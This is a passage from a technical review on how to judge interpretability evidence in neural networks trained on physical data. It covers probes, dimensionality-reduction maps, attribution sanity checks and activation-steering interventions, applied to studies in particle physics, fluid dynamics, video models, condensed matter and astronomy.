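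Kuntz and colleagues report that the flat layout, including the angles between class borders, changed each time they trained the three-class version, while the geometry defined by F stayed the same. The directions are therefore more trustworthy than the shape of the map. But the directions describe the second network, which was trained to predict both the classes and the physical quantities, so some of the order comes from that training. One path between typical Z-boson and top jets also crossed a part of the map without real jets, where the predicted quantities may be unphysical.

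### Lane changes, layer by layer

Mammen and colleagues used maps and probes on the same layers of a network that generates traffic scenarios for testing driver-assistance systems. Its encoder compresses a recorded lane change into ten numbers, from which its decoder reconstructs the car's path and speed. They trained it on about 44,600 manoeuvres on German motorways and extracted 12 physical quantities from each. Six of them gave these values of R²:

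| Quantity | Linear probe on the ten numbers | Nonlinear probe on the ten numbers | Linear probe on the first decoder layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting sideways position | 0.952 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Starting speed | 0.941 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| Change in speed | 0.756 | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| Time before the lane change | 0.097 | 0.502 | 0.492 |
| Duration of the lane change | 0.071 | 0.456 | 0.457 |
| Time after the lane change | 0.111 | 0.658 | 0.645 |

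The last two columns are almost identical, probably because the first decoder layer works like the hidden layer of the nonlinear probe. Both compute many weighted sums of the ten numbers and replace negative results with zero. A linear probe on a wide layer can therefore be as powerful as a nonlinear probe on a narrow one. A decoder with random weights might have produced much of the same improvement, so the higher scores are not evidence that the decoder learned to represent time.

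For each decoder layer, Mammen and colleagues also drew a PCA map coloured by the six types of manoeuvre and calculated the silhouette score on the map:

| Decoder layer | Silhouette of manoeuvre types | R², starting position | R², starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dense layer | 0.557 | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| First convolutional layer | 0.413 | 0.970 | 0.935 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.339 | 0.102 | Below 0 |
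| Third convolutional layer | 0.517 | 0.985 | 0.969 |
| Final dense layer | 0.643 | 0.991 | 0.982 |

The clusters are weak evidence of learned physics. Training had explicitly assigned each manoeuvre type its own region along one of the ten numbers, so the decoder received the types already separated. The scores also apply only to the flat maps, and in the first dense layer the leading component held just 23 per cent of the variance.

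Mammen and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the middle of the decoder preserves the physical quantities in a form that linear probes cannot read. Another linear probe recovered the complete output path from every layer with an R² of at least 0.99. That path begins with the starting position and speed, so a linear probe should be able to recover those too. A negative R² on held-out data often means that the probe has overfitted, so a stronger penalty might have removed the dip.

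The raw-input control also limits what the high scores can show, because the raw data sometimes scored higher than the network. Mammen and colleagues compared the best single number in the network with the best single principal component of the original manoeuvres. The network did better for starting position (0.762 against 0.676) but worse for change in speed (0.501 against 0.767). They also trained a small transformer on the same data. A linear probe recovered starting position and speed with R² of 0.999 and 1.000 from the principal components of the raw data, and 0.956 and 0.966 from the transformer's activations. The transformer did better for the duration of the lane change (0.267 against 0.127).

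In plots of individual numbers against physical quantities, the number trained to represent manoeuvre type formed separate clusters, while those that followed speed and final position formed continuous bands. Both arrangements can give a high R², so R² alone would not distinguish them.

### Features that changed as a fluid evolved

A researcher can also look for q among features that an algorithm extracted without using q. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) tried this on Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of the network. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation vector from a few features in a large set, here at most 32 of 22,528.

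The test data were simulations of fluid layers sliding past each other. For each time step, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald added up each feature's activity over the whole flow, then calculated its rank correlation with enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls. In their reference simulation, the best feature had a correlation of 0.85. The threshold from 100 random shuffles was 0.30, but about 10 per cent of all features exceeded it, so the test did little to identify the important ones.

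The shuffles also made the threshold too easy to pass. Two quantities that change gradually over time often correlate by chance, and shuffling the time steps destroys these gradual trends. Swapping whole enstrophy histories between simulations would have preserved them.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald then plotted where the features were active in the flow. At time step 15, the ten features with the highest correlations across all the simulations were active in very similar places in two simulations with different viscosities. This similarity disappeared at later steps, and features often responded inconsistently to similar-looking swirls. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald caution that these inconsistencies could come from the autoencoder, the choice of a single layer or the ranking method, rather than from Walrus itself.

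The ranking method probably contributed. It used each feature's total activity, so a feature could rank highly without being active where the fluid was swirling. A more direct test would be to train a probe to predict enstrophy at each position in the early steps of some simulations, then score it on the later steps of others. If it failed there but a probe trained on later steps succeeded, the layer would still encode enstrophy, but in a way that changed as the flow developed.

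## Testing whether the output depends on the quantity: attribution and intervention

Coloured maps and probes describe a hidden layer, but they don't show whether the network's output depends on the structure they reveal. Attribution divides an output among the parts of the input, while intervention changes the activations. Attribution is easier, but only intervention directly tests whether the network uses a quantity encoded in a layer.

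### Dividing an output among the inputs

Gradient saliency, the simplest attribution method, scores each input xᵢ by the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the network's output F changes when xᵢ changes slightly.

Suppose a network computes kinetic energy, F = ½mv², for a body with a mass of 2 kilograms and a speed of 3 metres per second. The output is 9 joules. The gradients are ½v² = 4.5 joules per kilogram for mass and mv = 6 joules per metre per second for speed. These gradients have different units, so the larger value for speed does not mean that speed matters more. Giving the mass in grams would divide its gradient by 1,000 without changing the physics.

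The gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if x had been 0. Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

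IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + s(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ds

For the kinetic-energy network, with a baseline of zero mass and zero speed, the scores are

- mass: 2 × ∫₀¹ ½(3s)² ds = 2 × 4.5 × ⅓ = 3 joules
- speed: 3 × ∫₀¹ (2s)(3s) ds = 3 × 6 × ⅓ = 6 joules

The scores always add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, which is 9 joules here. This property is called completeness. The scores are also in the units of the output, so measuring mass in grams instead of kilograms does not change them.

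Speed gets twice as much credit as mass because it is squared. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that when the output is a product of powers and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients divide the output in proportion to the exponents. Another popular method, the Shapley value, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values in every possible order and averages the changes. It gives mass and speed 4.5 joules each, because the energy stays at zero until both have been switched.

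The baseline matters as much as the method. If the baseline is a 2-kilogram body at rest, its mass is the same as the input's, so integrated gradients attribute all 9 joules to speed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that researchers should report them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

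None of these scores reveals what the hidden layers hold. One network might compute v² in its hidden layer and then multiply it by m/2, while another might compute the momentum mv and then multiply it by v/2. The two networks give the same output for every input, so their integrated gradients are always the same. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and treat it as a requirement for a good method, since an explanation of the output should not depend on irrelevant details of the network. But here the researcher wants to know those details. A linear probe could distinguish the two networks, because it would recover momentum exactly from a layer that holds mv and v but not from one that holds m and v².

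Attribution therefore shows which inputs mattered for a particular output, compared with a particular baseline, while a map shows how a layer arranges many inputs. When the physical quantity is an input, as speed is here, attribution can help to show whether the output depends on it. In a video, however, the inputs are pixels. If attribution highlights the ball, the network may be using the ball's speed, position, size or colour.

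Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks, starts from a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first give each filter k a weight, the average gradient of the output y over the Z positions in the filter's grid of activations Aᵏ:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

They then add up the weighted grids and replace negative totals with zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

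Suppose two filters have weights of 2 and −1. A position where their activations are 3 and 1 scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A position where they are 1 and 4 scores 2 − 4 = −2, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Removing negative scores makes sense for classification, where the aim is to find evidence for a class. But if the network predicts a continuous quantity such as temperature, the second position lowers the prediction and may matter just as much, yet it is blank on the map. Researchers should therefore also plot the negative scores when they apply Grad-CAM to a continuous quantity.

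Grad-CAM maps are coarse, with a grid of only 14 by 14 in the image networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. Although the method uses hidden activations, its maps show where in the input the evidence for an output lies but don't identify what that evidence is.

### Tests that an attribution map can fail

A convincing attribution map may have little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially when the weights are replaced. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could fit only by memorising them, and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

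Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This method computes gradients but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives sharper pictures. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, and the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores before and after stayed high. But when they included the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, a change that a reader looking only at the picture would have missed. The outline stayed visible partly because integrated gradients multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a bright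 object on a black background shows up whatever the weights are.

Later work has made the test harder to interpret. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an excellent score on the structural similarity index, a common measure of change, because unrelated noise patterns do not resemble each other. When they covered the parts of an image that each method rated as important and measured how much the network's prediction changed, guided backpropagation clearly did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients.

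Binder and colleagues also explain why a good attribution map should keep some of its structure when layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to a smooth patch of lake, that patch cannot affect the output, whatever weights the later layers have. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising one layer may leave the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones.

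*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a better-controlled version of the test. Each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network. A physicist could run the same test on clips of two balls by training one network to predict the speed of the red ball and another to predict the speed of the blue one. An attribution method that highlights both balls in both networks is unsuitable for finding out which ball each network relies on.

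Researchers still use the original test, with changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to 565 images but deliberately omits the structural similarity index. The choice of measure can determine the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomising the last three layers of a network left the maps from SplitLRP, a recent method, almost unchanged on two measures (similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00), but the structural similarity index fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

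A map that changes little under randomisation is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the method is useless, and a map that does change may still be wrong. For a claim about physics, the most useful version of the test shows maps from the trained and randomised networks side by side, because any feature that appears in both is not evidence of learning.

### Measuring electron repulsion from microscope images

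*Prediction of the Hubbard U parameter from scanning tunneling microscopy images* (Tanksale and Stauber, 2026) uses attribution to study the Hubbard U, the extra energy required for two electrons to be on the same atom. U is hard to measure in twisted bilayer graphene, two sheets of carbon atoms with one rotated slightly relative to the other. Tanksale and Stauber simulated microscope images of the material for different values of U, converted them into patterns of spatial frequencies, and trained convolutional networks to predict U from these patterns.

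The training and test images covered whole-number values of U from 0 to 5 electronvolts. On test images with these values, their own network had an average error of 0.14 electronvolts and an R² of 0.984. On images with values between the whole numbers, the error rose to 0.50 electronvolts and R² fell to 0.87.

Each pattern has a bright central peak surrounded by smaller ones. Grad-CAM highlighted both the central and surrounding peaks when U was below about 1 electronvolt, and mainly the central peak when U was above about 4. Guided backpropagation highlighted the edges of the peaks, which Tanksale and Stauber took as confirmation that the network responds to changes in the peaks' width and relative strength. This is weak evidence, because guided backpropagation also highlighted edges in Adebayo and colleagues' networks with random weights, so the same map might appear without any training.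 Repeating the analysis on Tanksale and Stauber's network with random weights would be a quick check.

The raw images were already well organised by U. Their first principal component accounted for 56.8 per cent of the variance and changed almost steadily with U, and a linear formula based on the leading components predicted U with an R² of about 0.91. An overlay of U on one of the network's hidden layers would therefore be weak evidence of learning, even if U had not been the target.

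Tanksale and Stauber also suggest that the electrons' behaviour may change at a U of about 2.7 electronvolts, partly because the first component crosses zero there and the third reaches its maximum. Neither feature is good evidence of a physical change. PCA subtracts the mean, so a component that changes steadily as U goes from 0 to 5 has to cross zero somewhere near the middle. PCA also tends to give any smooth sequence a later component that peaks in the middle.

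In the most informative test, Tanksale and Stauber added mild noise, blur and scan lines to the images while keeping the main peaks visible. The network trained on clean images then had an average error of 3.04 electronvolts and an R² of −4.39. Always answering 2.5 electronvolts would have given an average error of about 1.5. A network trained on mildly disturbed images reached an R² of 0.950 on new images disturbed in the same way, and 0.866 on images with a different kind of distortion.

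The clean-trained network must have relied on some detail that the disturbances altered, even though the peaks were still there. An attribution map that highlights a peak cannot show which property of the peak the network uses. Changing one property of the input at a time, such as the width of the peaks or their relative brightness, can narrow this down.

### Removing a direction and adding one

Changing the input tests whether the output depends on something in the image. To test whether the output depends on a quantity represented in a hidden layer, the researcher has to change that layer's activations and let the rest of the network run as usual.

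Suppose a probe or a map suggests that a layer holds q along the direction u, a vector of length 1. The researcher can remove that direction from an activation vector a by subtracting the part of a that lies along it:

a′ = a − (u·a)u

For several mutually perpendicular directions, stored as the columns of a matrix Q, the formula is a′ = a − QQᵀa.

In the earlier example of a layer that holds a ball's speed and starting height, a clip might have the activation vector (5, 1.2). Removing speed gives (0, 1.2). The output is the sign of the height, so it does not change, and the researcher can correctly conclude that the network does not use speed. Removing height gives (5, 0), and the network can no longer tell the upper half of the frame from the lower half.

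A speed of zero is outside the range of 1 to 7 metres per second in the clips, so later layers may respond to it abnormally. It is often better to replace the value with its average:

a′ = a − (u·(a − ā))u

Here ā is the mean activation vector. This changes the example to (4, 1.2), which removes the differences in speed between clips without creating an unusual value.

Adding a direction, often called steering, is a more specific test:

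a′ = a + αu

The number α sets the size and sign of the push. If the network uses the layer's value of speed to predict where the ball will be next, a positive push along the speed direction should move the predicted position farther along the ball's path, and a negative push should move it back. Removing a direction can damage the output for many reasons, but a change with the expected sign is hard to explain unless the network uses the quantity.

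The direction u often comes from the weights w of a linear probe, with u = w/‖w‖. Adding αu then raises the probe's prediction by exactly α‖w‖ in any layer, even one whose contents the network ignores. The test therefore has to measure the network's output, or at least something that the probe's weights do not determine.

Maps, probes and attribution cannot replace this test, because none of them changes q in the layer while leaving everything else in place. Gradients come closest, because they estimate what steering would do. For a small push of size α along the direction u, the change in output S is approximately α(u·∇S), where ∇S is the gradient with respect to the layer's activations. This estimate can fail for larger pushes. For example, the gradient is zero where S is locally flat, even if a larger push would change S.

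A negative result can be misleading if the layer holds more than one copy of the quantity. Suppose the first activation is the speed, with a variance of 4, and the second is the speed plus noise with a variance of 1. A probe will use only the first, so removing the probe's direction leaves the noisy copy intact. A second probe can still explain 80 per cent of the variance in speed from that copy, and later layers may be able to use it too.

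A positive result needs its own controls. Large changes can disrupt a network regardless of what they remove, so the researcher should compare the intervention with changes of the same size in random directions. The intervention should also leave outputs unrelated to q roughly the same.

### Steering the direction of a rolling ball

Joseph and colleagues used both kinds of intervention on video encoders, mainly V-JEPA 2. They concentrated on a region about a third of the way through the network, which they call the Physics Emergence Zone. Direction of motion becomes readable there, while speed and the size of an acceleration become readable in much earlier layers. In the same region, probes trained to tell possible from impossible events improved from near-chance accuracy to between 85 and 95 per cent.

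In the early layers, information about direction is tied to particular places in the frame. By layer 8 of the 24-layer version, a probe could read direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

To study individual units, they modelled each one's activation y as a function of the direction of motion θ:

y = β₀ + β₁cos θ + β₂sin θ

The angle at which this curve peaks is the unit's preferred direction. Tuning in the first layer was weak and disorganised, but at layer 8 the direction-selective units formed a ring, with preferred directions covering the full 360 degrees. Joseph and colleagues could not effectively steer the direction that the network represents by changing the activations only in the plane of this ring.

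They then looked for other directions in the layer that carry the same information. They trained a probe to predict the sine and cosine of the angle, removed the plane defined by its weights, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes could no longer predict the angle. Direction of motion took up about 40 to 50 dimensions in this region and as many as 80 near the output. This count includes noisy copies like the one in the two-activation example, so it does not mean that direction of motion consists of 40 separate quantities.

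To steer, they split each activation vector into the part inside these dimensions and the part outside. They kept the outside part and replaced the inside part with values for which all the probes would predict the target angle. Using a single probe's directions left an average error of more than 80 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected for eight evenly spaced angles if steering had no effect. Using all the probes' directions reduced the error to less than 0.5 degrees.

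The very small error partly reflects the method, which chooses the activations to satisfy the probes. Joseph and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They built the steering directions from 240 videos, trained a new probe on 103 others, and used it to read those videos after steering:

| Condition | Average error of the new probe |
|---|---|
| No steering, compared with the true direction | 4.9° |
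| No steering, compared with the target | 82.9° |
| Steering with 1 to 5 probes, compared with the target | Above 50° |
| Steering with 20 probes, compared with the target | 11.9° |

The new probe was not used to choose the steered activations, so the result is good evidence that direction is spread over many dimensions of the layer. It also shows that a clear ring on a map may contain only a small part of the layer's information about an angle. But because the new probe reads the same layer that was steered, the result does not show that later layers use direction, or that the model would now predict that the ball goes somewhere else. V-JEPA 2 was trained together with a second network that predicts the activations of missing parts of a video. A direct test would be to feed the steered activations to that network and check where its predictions place the ball.

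### Suppressing local attention

Joseph and colleagues' other intervention changed how the network computes direction. In a transformer, attention heads control how much each patch draws on information from the others. In the Physics Emergence Zone, some heads draw mainly on patches that are close together in space and time. The team set the attention between nearby patches to zero in this region and rescaled the rest. They defined "nearby" by distance in patches, by distance in time steps of two frames each, or by both:

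| Attention suppressed | Direction, R² | Possible or impossible, accuracy | Ordinary image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Suppressing attention within 3 patches alone left R² at 0.95, and suppressing it within one time step alone left it at 0.94, but the combination (last row) nearly eliminated the readable information about direction. Image classification hardly changed, so the intervention had not broken the network as a whole. This is strong evidence that the network needs local attention to make direction readable. Suppressing an equal amount of distant attention, or local attention in other layers, would show how specific the effect is.

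The table also shows that direction and the judgement of whether an event is possible depend on local attention in different ways. When attention was suppressed within 3 time steps, the judgement fell almost to chance, while direction stayed fairly readable. In the last row, direction was almost unreadable, but the judgement stayed well above chance.

Joseph and colleagues also argue that the network does not reuse direction to judge possibility, because the two sets of probes use nearly perpendicular parts of the layer. At layer 8, the dimensions for direction captured 12.9 per cent of those for possibility, close to the 13.3 per cent expected by chance, since direction took up 136 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions on this stricter count. But a network can calculate one quantity from another and store the result in perpendicular dimensions, as when it reads v from one activation and writes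 v² to another. To find out whether judgements of possibility depend on direction, the team would need to remove the direction dimensions from one layer and test those judgements in a later one.

### Steering physical plausibility

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) tried to steer a different property, whether a video encoder treats an event as physically possible. Alam trained linear probes on 12 layers of a smaller network, VideoMAE-base, using the same kind of matched videos. Alam then scaled the best probe's weights to length 1 and added the resulting steering direction to every patch.

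The results by depth look quite different from those of Joseph and colleagues. Accuracy was 69.8 per cent at the first layer, 70.1 per cent at layer 5 and 62.1 per cent at layer 7, with no sharp rise. The first two figures differ by much less than the variation between test folds. The contrast with Joseph and colleagues may be partly due to the network, since they also found no reliable jump in smaller models of a related type.

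Alam's scoring method is another possible explanation. When a probe was right less than half the time in validation, Alam reversed its answers and reported the new score, so even useless probes would score above 50 per cent on average. Matched videos make this worse if one video in a pair is in the training set and the other is in the validation set. A probe that memorises the first will tend to mislabel the second, and reversing its answers then makes it look accurate. Keeping each pair in the same set and never reversing a probe's answers after seeing the validation results would remove the problem.

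Shifting the layer-5 activations by 5 units along the direction raised the estimated probability that an event was impossible to 1, and shifting them by −5 units lowered it to 0. But the estimate came from the same layer-5 probe whose weights supplied the direction, so adding that direction at layer 5 has to raise the probe's score, whatever the network does with the information.

The test of different layers has a related flaw. Adding the direction at any layer from 0 to 5 changed the probe's classification of a quarter of the videos, while adding it at layers 6 to 11 changed none. Alam concludes that the physics representation is localised in layers 0 to 5. But the network computes layer 5 before layers 6 to 11, so changing those later layers could not affect a probe at layer 5, even if they were the only layers that mattered for the output.

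The pushes at layers 0 to 4 are more informative, because they passed through other layers before reaching the probe. They were still partly aligned with the intended direction when they reached it. The cosine similarity rose from 0.38 for a push at layer 0 to 0.72 for one at layer 4. A comparison with random pushes of the same size would show how much of the change in classification was specific to this direction.

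Alam also found that the steering direction was at 90.0 degrees to a direction for left or right motion, and took this as evidence that the network represents the two separately. But two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular, so one would expect an angle near 90 degrees even without any special separation.

### Steering a fluid simulation

Joseph and colleagues contrast their result with work on Walrus, the simulation network that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald searched for features related to enstrophy. They cite this work as showing that changes along a few directions in such a network can correspond to recognisable physical phenomena, whereas steering the ball's direction took changes along dozens. They suggest that the difference depends on the data and the training objective. It may also depend on the quantity, because an angle needs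 at least two dimensions while the strength of a vortex needs only one.

Walrus is well suited to a test of use because its output is a prediction of how a flow will develop. A researcher could average the activations for flows with vortices and for flows without them, and take the difference as the steering direction:

u = ā(with vortices) − ā(without vortices)

Adding αu to the activations for a smooth flow should then make vortices appear in the predicted flow, and subtracting αu from the activations for a swirling flow should weaken the predicted vortices. The researcher can measure enstrophy in the predicted flow without a probe, and check whether the steered flow still conserves mass. If a random vector of the same length does not have these effects, this would be strong evidence that the network uses the information along u to predict vortices.

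## Judging published maps

Readers can rarely rerun the analysis behind a published map, but the paper usually gives enough detail to work out how the quantity shown by the colours relates to the network's inputs and training target, and therefore how surprising the pattern is.

### Metals and insulators

Dynamical mean-field theory reduces a solid full of interacting electrons to a single atom in a bath of other electrons. A program called an impurity solver calculates how the atom behaves in a given bath. The result defines a new bath, and the cycle repeats until the old and new baths agree. The solver is the slow step, and *Neural network impurity solver for real-frequency dynamical mean-field theory* replaces it with a neural network.

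One input is the hybridisation function Δ(ω), which describes how strongly the atom and bath are coupled at each energy ω. The others are the repulsion U between two electrons on the atom, the atom's energy level ε, and a technical setting α. The target is the spectral function A(ω), the density of states available to electrons at each energy. Δ(ω) and A(ω) are each lists of 2,001 values. A(0) is above zero in a metal and zero in an insulator.

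The team took vectors for 5,441 samples from the cross-attention layers, where the network combines Δ(ω) with the three numbers. They reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions with PCA and then to two with UMAP, without reporting the UMAP settings. They concluded from the resulting map that the network has "internalized the essential physics". The map's two clusters, metals and insulators, differ in A(0), and its three regions differ in filling (the average number of electrons of each spin on the atom). The team call these regions distinct in the text but describe them only as "roughly clustering" in the figure's caption.

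Both colours follow from the target. A(0) is one of the 2,001 output values, and the filling n is the area under the curve below ω = 0:

n = ∫ A(ω) dω, from −∞ to 0

In addition, 4,942 of the samples, or 91 per cent, came from the training set, so some separation was to be expected.

The inputs also contain much of the answer. Each cycle sets the next bath by the rule Δ(ω) = (D²/4)·A(ω), where D is half the initial bandwidth. Once the calculation has converged, the input is the target multiplied by a constant, so a network could get A(0) right by copying the middle value of its input. This fits the team's error analysis, in which errors on test samples were smallest where the input and the correct output were most alike.

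The spacing of the energies makes the raw inputs even easier to separate. The energies run from −5D to 5D, and each interval is 1 per cent wider than the last, moving outwards from ω = 0, so about 54 per cent of the 2,001 values lie within 0.05D of ω = 0, the central 1 per cent of the range. The distance between two raw inputs therefore depends heavily on this region, where metals and insulators differ most. A map of the raw inputs would probably separate metals from insulators too.

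A similar shortcut works for the filling. With a symmetric bath, the atom is half full when ε + U/2 = 0, and raising ε empties it. The sign of ε + U/2, a weighted sum of two inputs, therefore sorts most of the doped samples (those above or below half filling) into the right group. Insulators are an exception because their filling can stay at one half over a range of ε.

The paper reports neither a raw-input control nor an untrained one. Four tests would settle most of the question:

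- Calculate the neighbourhood hit for metals and insulators on the raw inputs, on several untrained networks and on the trained network, using only held-out samples.
- Look at early cycles. Every calculation starts from the same Δ(ω), so Δ(0) and A(0) are not yet proportional. If the vectors of these samples group by A(0) instead of Δ(0), the network has done part of the calculation by this layer.
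- Map the team's less successful network. The training data had values of α from 0.075 to 0.150, but the physical answer is at α = 0. A version trained without a term for how A changes with α got the overall shape of the physical spectra wrong. If its map has the same clusters, they are not a sign that a network has the physics right.
- Push an insulator's vector towards the average metal vector. A(0) should rise while the total area under A(ω) stays at 1, and random pushes of the same length should not have this effect.

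The paper's other results are better evidence than the map that the network predicts the physics well. The network works inside the full cycle, its spectra closely match those of a conventional solver, and it reproduces the change from metal to insulator near U = 3D. The map supports only the narrower claim that, in these layers, the samples plotted, most of them from the training set, group by two properties of the target.

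### Colours that come from the network's own output

A map is even less likely to fail the test when its colours show the network's own predictions. *Determining star formation histories and age-metallicity relations with convolutional neural networks* (Galceran, Sánchez-Blázquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on simulated observations to work out when the stars in part of a galaxy formed. The network takes a spectrum of 1,761 points and the brightness in five filters, and predicts the mass of stars in each of 16 age groups and their metallicity, the share of elements heavier than helium. A middle layer compresses the inputs to 40 numbers.

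They mapped these 40 numbers for the test set with UMAP, without giving the settings, and reported "clean, monotonic gradients" in average age and metallicity. Using test data was a good choice, but according to the captions, the colours show the network's own predictions. The later layers calculate those predictions from the 40 numbers by a continuous function, so two inputs with nearly the same 40 numbers get nearly the same prediction. Any map that keeps neighbours together will therefore vary smoothly in colour, even if the network has random weights and its predictions are useless.

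Colouring the map by the true ages would be a fairer test. The result would probably look similar, because the predicted mass-weighted ages typically scatter by only about 30 per cent around the true ones. But Galceran and colleagues had already measured that accuracy directly, so the gradient adds little information.

Their other overlays are more useful. When they coloured the same map by prediction error, they found no region where the network's predictions were consistently too high or too low. This test could have revealed such a region, and it matches their stated purpose of checking how the network behaves across different kinds of input.

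Galceran and colleagues also coloured the map by dust, which the network was not trained to predict. The dust values were evenly mixed across the map, and they concluded that dust plays a secondary role. This is weak evidence for the diffuse dust between the stars, because its optical depth hardly varied in the simulations (a standard deviation of 0.08). By their dust formula, a change of that size alters the ratio between the blue and red ends of the spectrum by only about 2 per cent. The network could have encoded such a small effect without it showing on the map, and a probe on the 40 numbers would be a better test. The team also found that errors in age and metallicity did not depend on the amount of dust, which is stronger evidence that dust does not distort the network's estimates.

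One test of which inputs mattered was to replace parts of the input with values drawn at random from the whole dataset. Replacing the brightness in one near-ultraviolet filter raised the average bias in the predicted ages of the youngest systems from 15 to 100 per cent. The predictions therefore depend on that filter, and the map could not have shown this dependence.

A map can be coloured by uncertainty, which is another quantity that comes from the network itself. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of networks to separate real transients, such as supernovae, from false detections. Both appear when astronomers subtract an old image of the sky from a new one, and the networks take 30-by-30-pixel cutouts as input. The team's analysis of an internal layer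 indicates that uncertainty follows the boundary between the two classes.

Much of that pattern is to be expected. If a network gives a detection probability p of being real, its uncertainty is often measured by the entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at the usual boundary of p = 0.5 and only 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also considered methods based on disagreement among several networks. That disagreement can be high for unusual inputs far from the boundary, so the pattern is less automatic with those methods.

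They also report that the model distinguishes subclasses of false detection, which is more interesting because all false detections had the same training label. The natural comparison is with the raw cutouts, since a badly aligned subtraction and a cosmic ray already look different in the pixels.

The training labels create another possible shortcut. The 51,550 examples labelled as transients were artificial sources added to real images, while the 43,607 labelled as false were ordinary survey detections, including some genuine transients. A network could tell the two groups apart by learning what an artificial source looks like, and a map coloured by training label would look just as good. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues guarded against this with a separate evaluation set of 4,820 detections from human-inspected objects, 2,551 of them real transients. They describe interpretability analyses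 as "primarily qualitative" and evaluate the uncertainty estimates separately.

### Properties that accompany the target

Training on one property can make a map look organised by several others. In *Is Morphology All You Need?*, Alfonzo, Iyer and colleagues (2026) took a transformer trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it to predict a galaxy's stellar mass and specific star formation rate (star formation rate divided by stellar mass) from a small three-colour image. They made a UMAP map of the transformer's 768-number vectors, using 15 neighbours, a min_dist of 0.1 and Euclidean distance. The map combined training and test galaxies, but they checked that their results held for the test set alone.

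Galaxies with prominent bulges and little star formation lay on one side of the map, and star-forming discs lay on the other. Alfonzo and colleagues concluded that the transformer had "learned a meaningful representation that links visual structure to physical state". The transformer was trained to predict mass and star formation, so it is unsurprising that both vary steadily across the map. Bulge prominence was not a training target, but it is strongly related to star formation. Colouring galaxies with similar star formation rates by bulge prominence would show whether the layer contains information about bulges beyond what star formation explains. Comparing the map with one from the same transformer before fine-tuning would show how much of the order came from learning the two targets.

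Their boldest claim concerns dust. Within the star-forming group, the map has a gradient in dust, which they attribute to "internal dust geometry rather than just global color". They also trained models on different inputs, and the results bear directly on this claim. The figures below are the typical scatter of the predictions, so lower is better:

| Input | Specific star formation rate (log scale) | Dust |
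|---|---|---|
| Three-colour image | 0.438 | 0.303 |
| Image in one filter | 0.725 | 0.540 |
| Three-colour image, half size | 0.636 | 0.437 |
| Three-colour image, quarter size | 0.641 | 0.432 |
| Total brightness in five filters, no image | 0.741 | 0.617 |

An image in one filter contains no colour information, yet it predicted dust slightly better than brightness in five filters did, so shape, size and brightness carry some information about dust. But removing the colour raised the scatter for dust by 78 per cent, so the full model relies heavily on colour. The dust values came from fitting models to each galaxy's brightness in seven filters, which makes a link with colour even more likely. To support the claim about geometry, the team could remake the map from the one-filter vectors, or check whether the dust gradient remains among galaxies of the same colour.

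Alfonzo and colleagues offer the map for "qualitative assessment". They warn that the transformer may take shortcuts, such as judging distance from apparent size and brightness or working as a "highly complex color-magnitude interpolator".

### Comparing networks with different training

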